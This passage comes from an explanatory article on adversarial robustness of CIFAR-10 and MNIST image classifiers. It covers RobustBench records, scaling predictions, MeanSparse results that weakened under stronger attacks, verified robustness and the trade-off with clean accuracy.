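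Better images could lower the loss more than a great deal of extra computation. The formula predicts a loss of 0.53 with perfect images and 10^25 operations, close to the minimum of 0.48. With images from one of the best generators the team tested, it predicts a loss of 0.56 even with unlimited computation.

These predictions go far beyond the experiments. By the team's cost formula, the largest run used to fit the curve took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so the estimate of 10^30 extends the curve by a factor of about four billion. All the networks were WideResNets trained with the same method, and a better method could have a different curve. The prediction of slow near-term growth is safer than the exact ceiling because it stays closer to the measurements.

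### The highest robust accuracy so far

The 73.71% network was still at the top of RobustBench's list in April 2026. One entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but it is the same network with a step called MeanSparse added after training. MeanSparse replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average itself, which should remove much of an attacker's change.

This step also makes gradients less useful to an attacker. A stronger attack replaced the step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, much as Chen and colleagues had done for rounding, and lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. A second MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of its unmodified version, so both apparent gains came from using too weak an attack.

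Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports higher robust accuracy after replacing the last layer of existing robust networks with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. These examples combine averages from training with averages over the other images the network is classifying at the same time. On the 73.71% network, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

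Wang recognised that the new layer would hinder gradient attacks, so the tests also used attacks on the original classifier, attacks on a smoothed version of the new one, and the gradient-free Square Attack. But Wang used only a quarter of the test images and fewer attack steps than usual, so the 76.4% is not comparable with RobustBench's scores. After what happened with MeanSparse, other researchers need to evaluate the result fully before it can count as a record.

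Without any added or generated images, the best figure is much lower. Huang (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, traces how it rose:

| Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD training | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% |
| Early stopping | 53.42% |
| Larger network and improved training (2020) | 57.20% |
| Stronger alteration of the training images | 60.07% |
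| Improved network design | 61.10% |

The improved design has 147 million parameters and beat the previous best, which has 267 million. RobustBench does not list either of the last two networks. Its best entry trained without added or generated images has 58.09% robust accuracy.

MNIST has had less room for improvement. Melis and colleagues reached 94.64% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, compared with 88.50% for the MIT group's released network. They trained one network with PGD, then trained a second to match its answers on attacked images while keeping a provable upper limit on its own loss low. They calculated this limit from the lowest and highest values each unit could take under any permitted change.

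A verification program proved that this MNIST network has at least 93.98% robust accuracy, so a better attack could lower the 94.64% by at most 0.66 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 record has no such guarantee. Melis and colleagues tried to verify their ordinary PGD-trained networks, which have only seven layers, but the program could neither prove nor disprove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

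For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest proved robust accuracy in the comparison is 40.39%, achieved by a specially designed network. This is still about 54 points lower than for MNIST. Some of that gap exists because it is hard to prove robustness for large networks, so it is a poor estimate of the true difference.

### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, though by less than it did in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The robust networks average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%.

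Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks. The robust networks average 7.6 points lower in clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, close to the 7.9-point drop in the original experiment. But this average includes many older networks. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

The network with 73.71% robust accuracy has 93.68% clean accuracy. The ordinary WideResNet that Bunzel used as a stand-in for the large robust networks has 95.34%, so robust training may now lower clean accuracy by less than 2 points for such networks. The true drop is probably somewhat larger, because the ordinary network was not trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

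Some researchers have reduced the loss of clean accuracy further by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. The combination with the highest clean accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 95.23%, but its robust accuracy is 68.06%. On MNIST, a network can be robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues' network, trained with PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.3, has 99.43% clean accuracy.

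The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100, where robust networks average 17.5 points below ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training photographs as CIFAR-10 but more classes, so each class has fewer examples and more classes that resemble it. Either difference could explain the larger loss.

### What each resource contributed

Under AutoAttack, the gap between the released MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks was 44.5 points. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen by 29.7 points, which would have closed two-thirds of the gap if MNIST had not improved. But Melis and colleagues reached 94.64% on MNIST, so CIFAR-10 is still 20.9 points behind and slightly more than half of the gap has closed. Without added or generated images, CIFAR-10 would be 33.5 points behind.

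Three networks on RobustBench give a rough idea of where the 29.7 points came from:

- **Better training methods, 14.0 points.** A WideResNet-34-10 from 2022 reached 58.04%, with the original photographs and the same network design that RobustBench lists for the MIT group's network.
- **Generated images, 9.7 points.** A WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.73% with 20 million generated images.
- **A larger network, more images and more compute, 6.0 points.** The WideResNet-94-16 reached 73.71%.

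The exact shares depend on the order of the steps, because each resource makes the others more useful. For example, a large network gains little without extra images, so it would have contributed less if it had come first. The last two figures also include some improvements in training methods made after 2022. Even so, better methods clearly contributed about as much as the extra images, parameters and computation combined.

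Returns have diminished. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2017 and October 2020, but by less than 8 in the next four years. The last rise, from 71.59% to 73.71%, took a larger network and more compute. RobustBench had no newer record by April 2026, although that may partly reflect less interest in the problem, since all 98 networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

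Part of the remaining gap also comes from attacked photographs that no longer show their original class. When the Livermore team excluded 727 attacked photographs that people could not reliably recognise, the record network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The gains from added images are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. They are equally consistent with the view that CIFAR-10's classes are more complex than MNIST's, because varied and easily confused classes need more examples.

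The gains from larger networks fit the complexity explanation somewhat better than the data-shortage explanation. In the Gaussian model, a linear classifier is sufficient given enough data, so a shortage of images alone would be no reason to use hundreds of millions of parameters.

Generated images make it harder to test whether a shortage of data explains the gap. The record network was trained on about 6,000 times as many different images as CIFAR-10 contains, yet its robust accuracy is still well below that reached on MNIST. This is weaker evidence against a simple shortage than it would be if the images were new photographs, because the generators learned from the same 50,000 photographs and may miss kinds of cats or ships that those do not show. However, training on the generated images raised robust accuracy by about 10 points, so the original photographs must contain useful information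 that direct adversarial training does not extract.
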